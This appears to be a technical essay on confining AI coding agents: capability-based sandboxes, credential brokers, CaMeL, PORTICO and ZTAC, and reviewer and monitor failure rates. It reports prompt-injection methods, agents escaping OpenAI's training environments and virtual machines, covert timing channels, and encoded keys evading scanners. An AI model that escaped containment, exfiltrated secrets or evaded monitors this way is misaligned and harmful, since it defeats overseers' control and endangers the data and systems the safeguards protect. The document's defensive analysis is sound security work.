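The check takes the same short time however large the program is, because the result depends on the program's starting capabilities, not its code. A tax program written to steal data could pass, since it would have no way to send the data to its author. The customer can also use another trusted part of the system to check whether the constructor is genuine. Shapiro concedes that an attacker who replaced both with fakes could deceive the customer.

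*Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism* (Shapiro and Weber, 2000) proves that this kind of check, which EROS uses, is enough to confine a program. The proof applies to a mathematical model that covers EROS and similar systems. In that model, a program that passes the check can write to outside objects only through capabilities the customer has authorized, even if it starts other programs and exchanges capabilities with them.

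The proof doesn't show that the EROS code matches the model. It also doesn't cover timing channels, which a program can create by slowing down a shared processor, even without a capability for anyone else's files. In Lampson's terms, the result rules out storage channels through objects the program has no authority to change. The program can still leak data through the bill, because the customer has to authorize some output, and through covert channels.

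Later work has verified the code of seL4, a capability-based kernel, but *Case Study* (2023), a paper on using hardware capabilities to secure a version of Linux, notes that seL4 doesn't currently protect against timing channels. Revocation can also leak information. In seL4, one partition of the system could sometimes observe that another had deleted a capability, so the developers had to restrict some operations between partitions to prove that partitions couldn't leak information to each other.

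A company could usefully ask the constructor's question about a coding agent's sandbox, too. For a Claude Code cloud session with network access turned off, two connections would be left to examine, one to Anthropic's API and one to the GitHub proxy.

### Credential brokers and the git proxy

Dennis and Van Horn's design included a forerunner of the credential broker. A job could call a protected service at approved entry points, and the service could change data that the job itself could not access.

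The git proxy for Claude Code on the web is a current example of a broker. Anthropic described it in October 2025, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code* reported the same sequence:

1. The git program in the sandbox sends its request to the proxy with a credential made for that purpose and limited in scope.
2. The proxy checks the credential and the contents of the request.
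3. If both are acceptable, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

The proxy gives the agent only part of the user's access, and that access can be revoked at the proxy. The agent could still copy the sandbox's credential, but GitHub won't accept it. An outsider with a copy would have to present it to the proxy, so the proxy should accept it only from the session that received it. The session-token fix to Claude Cowork follows the same principle.

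But the proxy is also a deputy, since it uses the engineer's authority to carry out the agent's requests. It no longer checks which branch a push updates, so the agent can push to any branch the engineer can, unless the customer's GitHub rules prevent it. As at Tymshare, the party that names the target is not the one whose authority is used.

A stricter proxy could issue a credential for one branch and ignore any branch name in the agent's request. The agent then couldn't select the wrong branch, but the engineer would have to start a new grant if the work needed a second branch.

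A broker also has to restrict how it uses a secret, as the job launcher described earlier does. Otherwise an agent that has never seen the cloud key could still start forty GPU jobs through the broker.

### Keeping hostile text out of the plan

A broker can check whether the agent's grant covers a request, but not whether the request originated with the user or with a malicious web page. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that is designed to address this. CaMeL separates control flow, the order in which an agent takes actions, from the untrusted data those actions handle.

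CaMeL uses two models. A privileged model sees the user's request but not the untrusted data, and writes a short program to carry out the task. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, this software checks whether a security policy allows the call to use those values.

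Suppose an engineer asks an agent to email a private test report to the contact listed in the project's notes. The privileged model writes a program that opens the notes, extracts an address and sends the report. If someone has added "delete the repository" to the notes, that instruction has no effect, because the program contains no such step.

An attacker could still replace the contact's address with their own. The program would then follow the engineer's steps but send the report to the attacker. Separating control flow doesn't prevent this, so CaMeL also needs its record of where values came from. A policy could require the engineer's approval before the agent sends private data to an address taken from a file that outsiders can edit.

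CaMeL uses "capabilities" to mean labels that describe a value's origin and permitted readers. An ordinary capability, in Dennis and Van Horn's sense, gives its holder access to an object. Checking CaMeL's labels can therefore prevent some mistakes that ordinary capabilities allow, such as when an agent is entitled to send email but takes the address from an attacker.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which assistants handle tasks such as email, banking and travel while some of the text they read contains hostile instructions. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that providers usually charge for. Its guarantees depend on policies that someone has to write, and strict policies can lead to frequent requests for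 approval.

The loss would probably be greater for coding. An agent repairing the training test can't know which file to edit until it has read the error message, and a third-party package may have produced that message. A fixed program could run the test, get a fix from the quarantined model, apply it and repeat. But hostile text could then influence the code, and once the code runs, it can do anything its sandbox permits. AgentDojo doesn't test this kind of work, so its results don't show how useful CaMeL would be for a coding agent.

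CaMeL also leaves some side channels open. For example, a program might use a private number to decide how many times to request a web page. The site's owner could then learn the number by counting the requests, even though none of them contained it.

### Grants that outlast their purpose

An agent that needs a permission for one step may keep it for the rest of the task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor between the model and its tools that withdraws temporary permissions when the step ends. PORTICO follows a contract that lists the agent's starting permissions, the extra permissions it may request, the events that end those extra permissions, and the actions the agent may never take.

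In the main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout setting to one source file and carry the change into a second. It also comes across an unrelated packaging note.

1. The agent starts with handles for the first file and its test. A handle is a reference that the monitor issues and checks, so the agent can't invent one.
2. The agent asks to read the packaging note. The contract has no rule that would allow this, so PORTICO refuses.
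3. The agent asks for the second file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues temporary handles for it.
4. The agent edits the second file and the tests pass. PORTICO cancels the temporary handles and stops offering them to the model.
5. If the agent tries to use an old handle, PORTICO rejects the request before it has any effect.

The model can't extend a grant by giving a good reason, because PORTICO relies on events that the model can't simply assert, such as the result of a test that the monitor ran or an engineer's approval. An agent could still try to keep a grant by leaving the tests broken, so the contract in the example also ends the grant when that phase of the task finishes. A company could add a time limit as well.

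To measure the effect of withdrawing permissions, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same times but never cancelled them. In ten runs, the agent tried to reread a file after its grant should have ended. PORTICO refused every time, and the other version allowed it every time. The result was the same in six tests where a model received a hostile instruction to reuse an old handle to change files, alter Git data or contact an outside server.

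These results follow almost directly from the design, because a system that never cancels a grant has no basis for refusing its reuse. They confirm that PORTICO's cancellation works, but they don't measure how often agents would misuse old permissions in practice. Santos-Grueiro says the live tests don't estimate how often such attacks succeed.

The larger tests give a better idea of the downside. They used Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small open-weight model. One group put tempting but forbidden files within reach, and another consisted mainly of coding tasks that needed extra access partway through.

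| Setup | Runs with a forbidden action, when tempted | Coding tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 100% | 97% |
| Fixed allowlist | 82% | 97% |
| Coarse sandbox | 86% | 97% |
| PORTICO, starting permissions only | 0% | 21% |
| PORTICO, with temporary grants | 0% | 87% |

Narrow permissions alone were safe but nearly useless for the coding tasks. Temporary grants recovered most of the lost work, though out of 185 runs, PORTICO still completed 19 fewer than the fixed allowlist. The same contract determined what PORTICO blocked and what the test counted as forbidden, so the zero counts of forbidden actions would miss anything harmful that the contract permitted by mistake.

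Santos-Grueiro also ran 14 tasks on real Python projects, including Flask and Requests. Every setup, including the one with full access, completed every task without a forbidden action. The test shows that PORTICO can work on real code, but not that it made these tasks safer. In another set of 42 runs, PORTICO completed 31, while the version that never cancelled grants completed all 42. Some grants ended too early, and the agent either had no approved way to renew them or didn't ask to.

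Hiding unavailable actions from the model had mixed results and matters less than cancelling the permission to use them. In one set of tests, PORTICO blocked 67 forbidden requests, compared with 84 when the model could see a broad menu under the same rules. In a smaller set, PORTICO blocked 48, compared with 39 with the broad menu.

PORTICO's guarantees apply only to actions that pass through the monitor. This is a serious limit for coding agents, because they write programs that run on their own. For example, an agent that has lost its handle for a file but can still edit and run a test could make the test open the file directly, and the monitor would detect only a permitted test command. To prevent this, the sandbox has to withdraw access to the file at the moment the agent loses its handle, as Sandlock's supervisor could. Someone also has to write the contract, and Santos-Grueiro didn't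 measure how long that takes.

### The training-test repair as a list of grants

In the example, an ordinary setup might give the agent the engineer's account and whatever the sandbox doesn't block. A capability-based version would start with a list like this:

| Object | Permitted operation | Expiry | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repository, as it stood when the task began | Read | End of the session | Repository administrator |
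| One new branch | Add commits | When the pull request opens, or after four hours | Operator of the git proxy |
| Approved library versions on the mirror | Download | End of installation | Mirror operator |
| The main build cache | Read | End of the session | Cache operator |
| The GPU job launcher | Start one ten-minute job from the template | After one use | Launcher operator |
| The test dataset | Read, by the GPU job only | End of the job | Dataset owner |
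| The company's account with the model provider | Send requests through the scaffold, up to $20 | End of the session | Account administrator |

Writing the list makes excess access easier to spot. An entry such as "GitHub" under objects, or "until further notice" under expiry, would show that someone still has to decide what the grant covers or when it ends. The dataset has its own row because the agent doesn't need to read it. The launcher can grant the job access directly.

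The people in the last column also need a way to act quickly. If an engineer notices at midnight that the agent is misbehaving, contacting seven administrators would take too long. The company could route the grants through one broker and give the engineer a switch that cancels them all. The company would also have to stop the GPU job, which might otherwise keep running on its own machine.

Suppose the agent then finds it needs an older version of the library. The installation grant has expired, so the agent requests a new one. The broker can automatically grant a single download if the version is on the approved list; otherwise, an engineer has to decide. A hijacked agent can make the same request, so the broker should base its decision on the approved list, not on the agent's explanation.

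Most of these grants would need extra software to enforce. The code host and the mirror may accept only ordinary tokens, which can't express "one new branch" or "one download". The broker has to translate between the two systems, and any unused authority in its tokens becomes available to the agent if the broker has a flaw. (The next section covers object-bound confinement and its tests.)

### What correct grants still allow

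Even if every control in the table worked perfectly, the agent could still hide private data in the branch, in its requests to the model or in the code it sends to the GPU machine.

The company can remove some of these paths by choosing the order of the grants. An agent can't put a secret into an output if its permission to write there ended before it read the secret. If the company closes the connection to the mirror before the agent opens the private repository, the agent can't send the repository's code out in package requests. Reopening the connection to fetch another library version would restore that path.

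Narrow grants can also combine to allow something that none of them allows alone. Permission to read a customer database and permission to edit a public web page may each be reasonable for an agent that maintains a company's website, but together they let it publish the database. The company would miss this if it reviewed the grants one at a time, so it has to consider everything the agent can read alongside everything it can write.

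A grant can also have effects beyond the object it names. If pushing to a branch starts an automated build that can publish software, permission to write to that branch may in practice be permission to publish software.

Finally, a capability can be unforgeable and revocable but still far too broad. A single capability for every repository in the company would prevent the agent from using anything outside them, but a hijacked agent could still read the product plans while repairing a test. Splitting the grant by repository would prevent that, but a repair involving several projects would require more requests. Splitting it by file would restrict access further, but engineers might end up approving requests all day and become less attentive, as Anthropic found with permission prompts.

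## Which controls bind, and how is that known?

A sandbox with no network connection is a binding control. Other controls influence or review what an agent does. Training influences its tendencies, while permission prompts and monitoring review its actions. These controls work only when a model or a person, such as an engineer who approves requests all day, judges correctly, so a company needs to know how often that happens.

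A control is not binding if someone can be talked into waiving it. Anthropic warns that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get Claude Code to run a command outside its sandbox.

### How often reviewers catch harmful actions

Claude Code originally asked the user before every file change, shell command and network connection, and Anthropic noticed approval fatigue within weeks. Users approved 93% of requests, but that rate doesn't measure how many harmful requests got through. To measure that, someone would have to plant harmful requests and count how many users refused.

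Anthropic found that adding a sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, so users might read the remaining ones more carefully. It also found that experienced users let Claude Code act without approval about twice as often as new users did, but interrupted it more. Interrupting works only if the user notices that the agent is doing something it shouldn't, which is harder when the commands are complicated or several agents are working at once.

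The reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, which go further than the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about four in every 1,000 harmless commands. If its misses were independent, an agent that attempted ten overeager actions would have an 84% chance of getting at least one past the reviewer (1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.84). Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

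OpenAI offers a similar reviewer for Codex. In preliminary experiments on transcripts from the July attack, OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. That would be enough to raise an alarm, but an agent may need only one unflagged action to send out a secret.

Reviewers may see nothing wrong when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In Anthropic's February exercise, such an instruction led Claude Code to send out an employee's credentials in 24 of 25 trials. All the trials used the same prompt, so 96% isn't a general success rate for such attacks.

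The prompt itself was also a potential hazard. When Anthropic's staff shared it in an internal Slack discussion, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack and might pick it up. They added a unique marker to the thread so they would notice if one did.

### What 100 attempts reveal

The attackers in the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, the success rate after 100 would be

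1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

An attacker who learns from each failure ought to do better than that, but these attackers did worse.

One possible explanation is that the model resists most attacks almost completely and is weak in a few situations. Suppose 7% of the benchmark's scenarios are vulnerable, and each attempt in those scenarios has a 1.4% chance of success. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds in only 5.3% of all scenarios.

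Rounding could also explain the gap. If the true rate for one attempt were 0.055%, Anthropic could still describe it as roughly 0.1%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be 5.4%.

After 1,000 attempts, an attacker's success rate would be 7% if the weakness is confined to a few scenarios and 42% if every attempt has the same small chance of success. The published figures don't show which explanation is closer to the truth. But an outsider who can comment on a public repository can easily make 100 attempts, so a company should choose its binding controls on the assumption that somebody will eventually hijack the agent.

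### Checking the object instead of the name

In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) assumes that the attacker controls the model, the scaffold and any code the agent writes, and can plant files in the project before the session begins.

Commey argues that many attacks on coding agents have the same cause. A check approves a name, such as a file path, and a later step turns the name into an object, such as the file that the system actually opens. The two can come apart in five places:

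- A file with a harmless name can be a symbolic link, which points to another file, such as one containing passwords.
- A command that someone approved as read-only can have options that write files or run code.
- Git can discover and obey settings that arrived with the project.
- An editor or other tool may later run a file that the agent saved as ordinary project data.
- The agent can change what a name refers to after a person has approved the request.

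Commey's design, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), puts the agent in a cell, a sandbox where it can load its own software, read its own signing key and contact a broker. It can't open network connections, start programs or even read the project's files directly. The broker handles each request in six steps:

1. It checks the request's signature and rejects repeats of earlier requests.
2. It works out which object the request would affect.
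3. It applies the policy to that object and allows the request, refuses it or holds it for a person.
4. If a person has to decide, it waits for an approval. The approval covers one request on one object, works once and expires after ten minutes.
5. It carries out the request, checking that it has reached the object it authorized.
6. It records the result in a signed log.

When the agent needs to run a program, the broker starts it in a separate sandbox built from the same policy. The program can't use the network or start other programs. The sandbox blocks any action that would need a person's approval. The system has about 3,200 lines of Commey's own code and runs on macOS.

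Commey tested five setups with 74 scripted attacks. The tests checked the attacks' actual effects, such as whether a unique string planted in a secret file had reached an outside server. The numbers in brackets in the table count attacks that the broker held for a reviewer who never answered.

| Type of attack | Attacks | No controls | Allowlist | Allowlist and command sandbox | Broker without the cell | Full ZTAC |
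|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or changing files | 15 | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Misusing programs | 21 | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 (2) | 0 (2) |
| Leaving files for other tools to run | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Sending data over the network | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 (1) | 2 (1) |
| Forging or repeating requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misusing approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bypassing the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 (1) |
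| Total successes | 74 | 74 | 66 | 56 | 12 (13) | 2 (14) |

The allowlist here covers commands and file paths as well as network destinations. It stops few attacks because it identifies all of these by name. The command sandbox stops ten more, mainly by preventing programs from writing outside the project or opening network connections. But it lets programs read any file on the computer, and it doesn't confine the agent itself. It also doesn't stop attacks that leave files for other tools, because the developer runs those tools later, outside the sandbox.

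The comparison is somewhat biased towards ZTAC. Commey designed both the attacks and the defence, and imitated commercial sandboxes instead of testing them. Eleven of the attacks forge requests or misuse approvals, and the simpler setups have no defences of that kind. Without those eleven, the allowlist and command sandbox still fail to stop 45 of 63 attacks, while ZTAC fails to stop two.

Ten of the attacks reproduce weaknesses that researchers disclosed in 2025 and 2026 in products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. All ten succeeded against the allowlist, and six still succeeded after the command sandbox was added. ZTAC blocked seven and held three for review.

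ZTAC's binding controls stopped 58 of the 74 attacks outright, and another 14 failed only because nobody approved them. If a reviewer approved requests at the 93% rate that Anthropic observed, about 13 of those 14 would succeed. A reviewer might do better with ZTAC because it displays the real target. If a harmless-looking link points to the password file, for example, the reviewer sees a request to read the password file. Commey used a simulated reviewer and didn't measure how accurate real people would be.

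### Removing one control at a time

To find out which parts of ZTAC mattered, Commey removed them and ran the attacks again.

| What Commey removed | Additional attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Approval for sensitive requests | 18 |
| The cell around the agent | 10 |
| Policy rules in the sandbox for programs | 7 |
| Working out the object before deciding | 5 |
| Signature checks | 3 |
| Strict rules on network destinations | 3 |
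| Protection against repeated requests | 2 |
| Scanning the address and headers of outgoing requests for secrets | 2 |
| Tying approvals to the object | 2 |
| The sandbox for programs | 2 |
| Special restrictions on Git | 1 |
| The Git restrictions and the program sandbox together | 5 |
| A safer way of opening files | 0 |
| The ban on programs starting other programs | 0 |
| Safer file opening and the ban together | 1 |

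Removing the whole program sandbox let in fewer attacks than removing only its rules, because ZTAC does not run general-purpose languages such as Python without a sandbox. This blocks attacks but also a good deal of ordinary work.

The last three rows show why removing controls one at a time can mislead. Safer file opening and the ban on starting programs each looked useless when removed alone, because the other still stopped the attack. With both removed, the attack worked in all ten trials.

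Commey also found eight flaws in ZTAC that the existing attacks had missed. Seven were mismatches between names and objects, which ZTAC is meant to prevent. In one case, after a reviewer approved a commit, the agent could add another file to it and still use the approval. Commey fixed all eight, but reports that extending the tests kept revealing new ways to disguise an object. The zeros in the attack table therefore apply only to the attacks tested.

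### What still got through, and what ZTAC costs

The two successful attacks sent a secret key to an approved site, once encoded and once split in two. ZTAC scans outgoing requests for recognizable keys, so either change defeated it. Both attacks used what Lampson would call a legitimate channel, and Commey's threat model excludes such leaks, as well as covert channels and kernel flaws.

Commey suggests tracking private data through to outgoing requests, or never giving one cell both secrets and a way to send data out. A coding agent that uses an outside model can't fully follow the second suggestion, because its requests to the model can carry data out.

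ZTAC also can't determine whether a change to a test or build file is safe. Only a review of the change can do that, and the file will run when the developer next builds the project.

ZTAC completed 43 of 46 single operations and 4 of 7 longer workflows, while the simpler setups completed all of them. The three failed workflows needed a Python virtual environment (a private set of packages for one project), a Git shortcut that ZTAC forbids, or one program to start another. Many build tools start other programs, so the training test in the running example might not run. Under ZTAC, Git also can't push over the network, so the company would have to add another way to deliver the branch.

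The delay is small by comparison, at about 4 milliseconds per request, or about four seconds for 1,000 requests. But Commey measured all this on one small Python project with scripted requests, and has not yet run an existing coding agent inside a cell.

### What OpenAI changed after July

OpenAI's August report describes a redesigned research environment with several layers meant to contain the damage if agents take over any single machine or service. Untrusted code must run in virtual machines. Separate controls restrict network access at the sandbox and across the surrounding cluster of machines. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach, as it did with the package mirror. It is also developing tools to shut down evaluations quickly.

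The independent investigation of the July attack provides no evidence on whether OpenAI's planned repairs work, because Wijk and colleagues had agreed to leave them out of scope. The first such evidence came from another escape.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer to harden its research environments and test them with simulated attacks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. On 20 September, a model in training still reached the internet through a misconfigured DNS server. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

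According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's most advanced models now train with a stored copy of the web instead of live access. OpenAI then had teams of its strongest models attack the new environment, using hundreds of billions of tokens.

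| Control | Status in OpenAI's August report | Evidence since then |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines for untrusted code | Required | Tested: some attacking agents escaped by combining several flaws |
| Two separate network layers | Being tightened | Tested: a model got out in September, but the later tests found no easy exit that monitors would miss |
| Supporting services isolated, restricted or replaced | Under way, with no test results | A badly configured DNS server provided the September exit |
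| Shutdown tools | In development | An automatic shutdown failed in September |

OpenAI sent fixes for the flaws to several open-source projects, including gVisor and the Linux kernel. Other attacking agents passed signals between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware, an example of Lampson's covert channel. OpenAI added monitoring for these signals, but this doesn't close the channel.

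The finding that agents had no easy exit "that monitors would miss" is weaker than a finding that they had no exit, because it depends on the monitors working and on somebody acting in time. OpenAI also ran the tests itself and expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about. Constantin adds that full isolation isn't yet possible, because the tests need some outside connections.

An outside test also casts doubt on relying on virtual machines alone. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, escaped three times from an ordinary virtual machine on a Linux computer. It first used known flaws in the host's kernel. After Dinaburg installed every update, it used publicly disclosed flaws that the updates hadn't yet fixed. When Dinaburg rebuilt the virtual machine's software from the latest source code, the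 model found several new flaws. Dinaburg had told the model to escape. An engineer using an agent to repair a test wouldn't give that instruction, but an attacker who hijacked the agent could.

METR's Ajeya Cotra told Axios that focusing only on secure test environments is a "losing battle" (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*). Cotra argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motives are the same, will try their hardest to find the remaining holes. On this view, a control binds only until an agent is capable enough to find its flaws, so developers also have to train models not to look for them.

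OpenAI has also concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI said in November that it now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate after studying the incident, so it already knew what to look for. An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and on 27 June they received one and let the agents continue.

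Under the new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a serious problem. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work. This could have prevented the July breach if the pause had worked, but the September shutdown did not work. Monitoring is also becoming less reliable as models learn to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

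### When layers fail together

The usual argument for several layers is that an attacker has to get past all of them. Suppose a company has three independent controls, and each fails once in 100 attempts. All three fail on the same attempt with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or once in a million. Now suppose there is also a one in 1,000 chance of a shared fault that disables all three, such as a stolen administrator password. The total becomes

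0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001001.

The shared fault makes failure about 1,000 times as likely and accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk. Making each control ten times as reliable, or adding a fourth control with the same weakness, would barely change the total risk. Halving the chance of the shared fault would almost halve the total risk.

OpenAI's mirror was a shared fault in this sense because the outbound network controls let agents contact it. A second network layer that also allowed connections to the mirror would have added no protection.

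ZTAC's broker and program sandbox could also share a fault, because they apply the same policy. This prevents mismatches between them, but if the policy omits a sensitive file, neither will protect it. Commey had to list the files that other tools are known to run, and a tool whose files are missing from that list would get past both.

The figure of one in a million also assumes that all three controls have to fail at the same moment, as OpenAI does when it says agents would have to get past independent controls "simultaneously". But an agent that breaks one control may be able to save its progress and work on the next. If it can make 100 independent attempts on each control, each with a 1% chance of success, it gets past any one control with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and past all three about 25% of the time. If it had to start again after each failure, its chance of getting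 past all three in 100 attempts would be only about 1 in 10,000.

This makes it especially valuable to reset the environment and raise an alarm at the first breach. A company could rebuild the sandbox after each task and replace any credentials the agent might have taken. Shared state can undo the reset, as it did when OpenAI's agents left a stolen signing key in the cache, where others found it six days later.

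The company in the training-test example could look for shared faults by listing what each control relies on. If the sandbox, the egress proxy and the job launcher run on one computer, a single escape may disable them all. If one administrator account can change all three, so can anyone who steals its password. Using separate computers and accounts costs money and slows administration. The company would also have to repeat this check, because OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes can together create a gap.

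### The controls compared

The first four controls in the table influence or review what the agent does, and the others are binding.

| Control | Aim it serves | What it assumes | Known failure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against prompt injection | All three, in part | Real attacks resemble the ones in training | 5–6% of attacks succeeded after 100 attempts | Falls mostly on the model's developer |
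| Approval by the user | All three, in part | The user reads and understands each request | Users approved 93% and paid less attention over time | Interruptions |
| Automatic review | Mainly limited authority | The reviewing model recognizes the harm | Missed about 17% of overeager actions | Blocks 0.4% of harmless commands |
| Monitoring and shutdown | All three, after a delay | Somebody can stop the agent in time | OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September | Staff on call, false alarms |
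| Virtual machine | Secrecy and integrity of the host | The agent can't find a flaw in the hypervisor or host | Agents escaped in tests by Dinaburg and OpenAI | Start-up time, less visibility |
| Egress allowlist | Secrecy | Outsiders can't collect data at an approved site | Cowork uploaded files to an outsider's account | Some tools stop working |
| Cap on outgoing data | Secrecy of large files | The cap covers every way out | Keys and one-bit facts still fit | Limits ordinary traffic |
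| Credential broker | Secrecy of keys, limited authority | The broker checks what each request does | Can't stop a leak that uses the attacker's own key | Another service to build and protect |
| Cache that only a trusted builder can write | Integrity, and secrecy between runs | Agents can't influence the builder | GitHub's rule still lets scheduled workflows write | Some repeated builds |
| Object-bound broker, as in ZTAC | Integrity, limited authority | The kernel, broker and policy are sound, and the reviewer is careful | An encoded key reached an approved site | Three of seven workflows failed |
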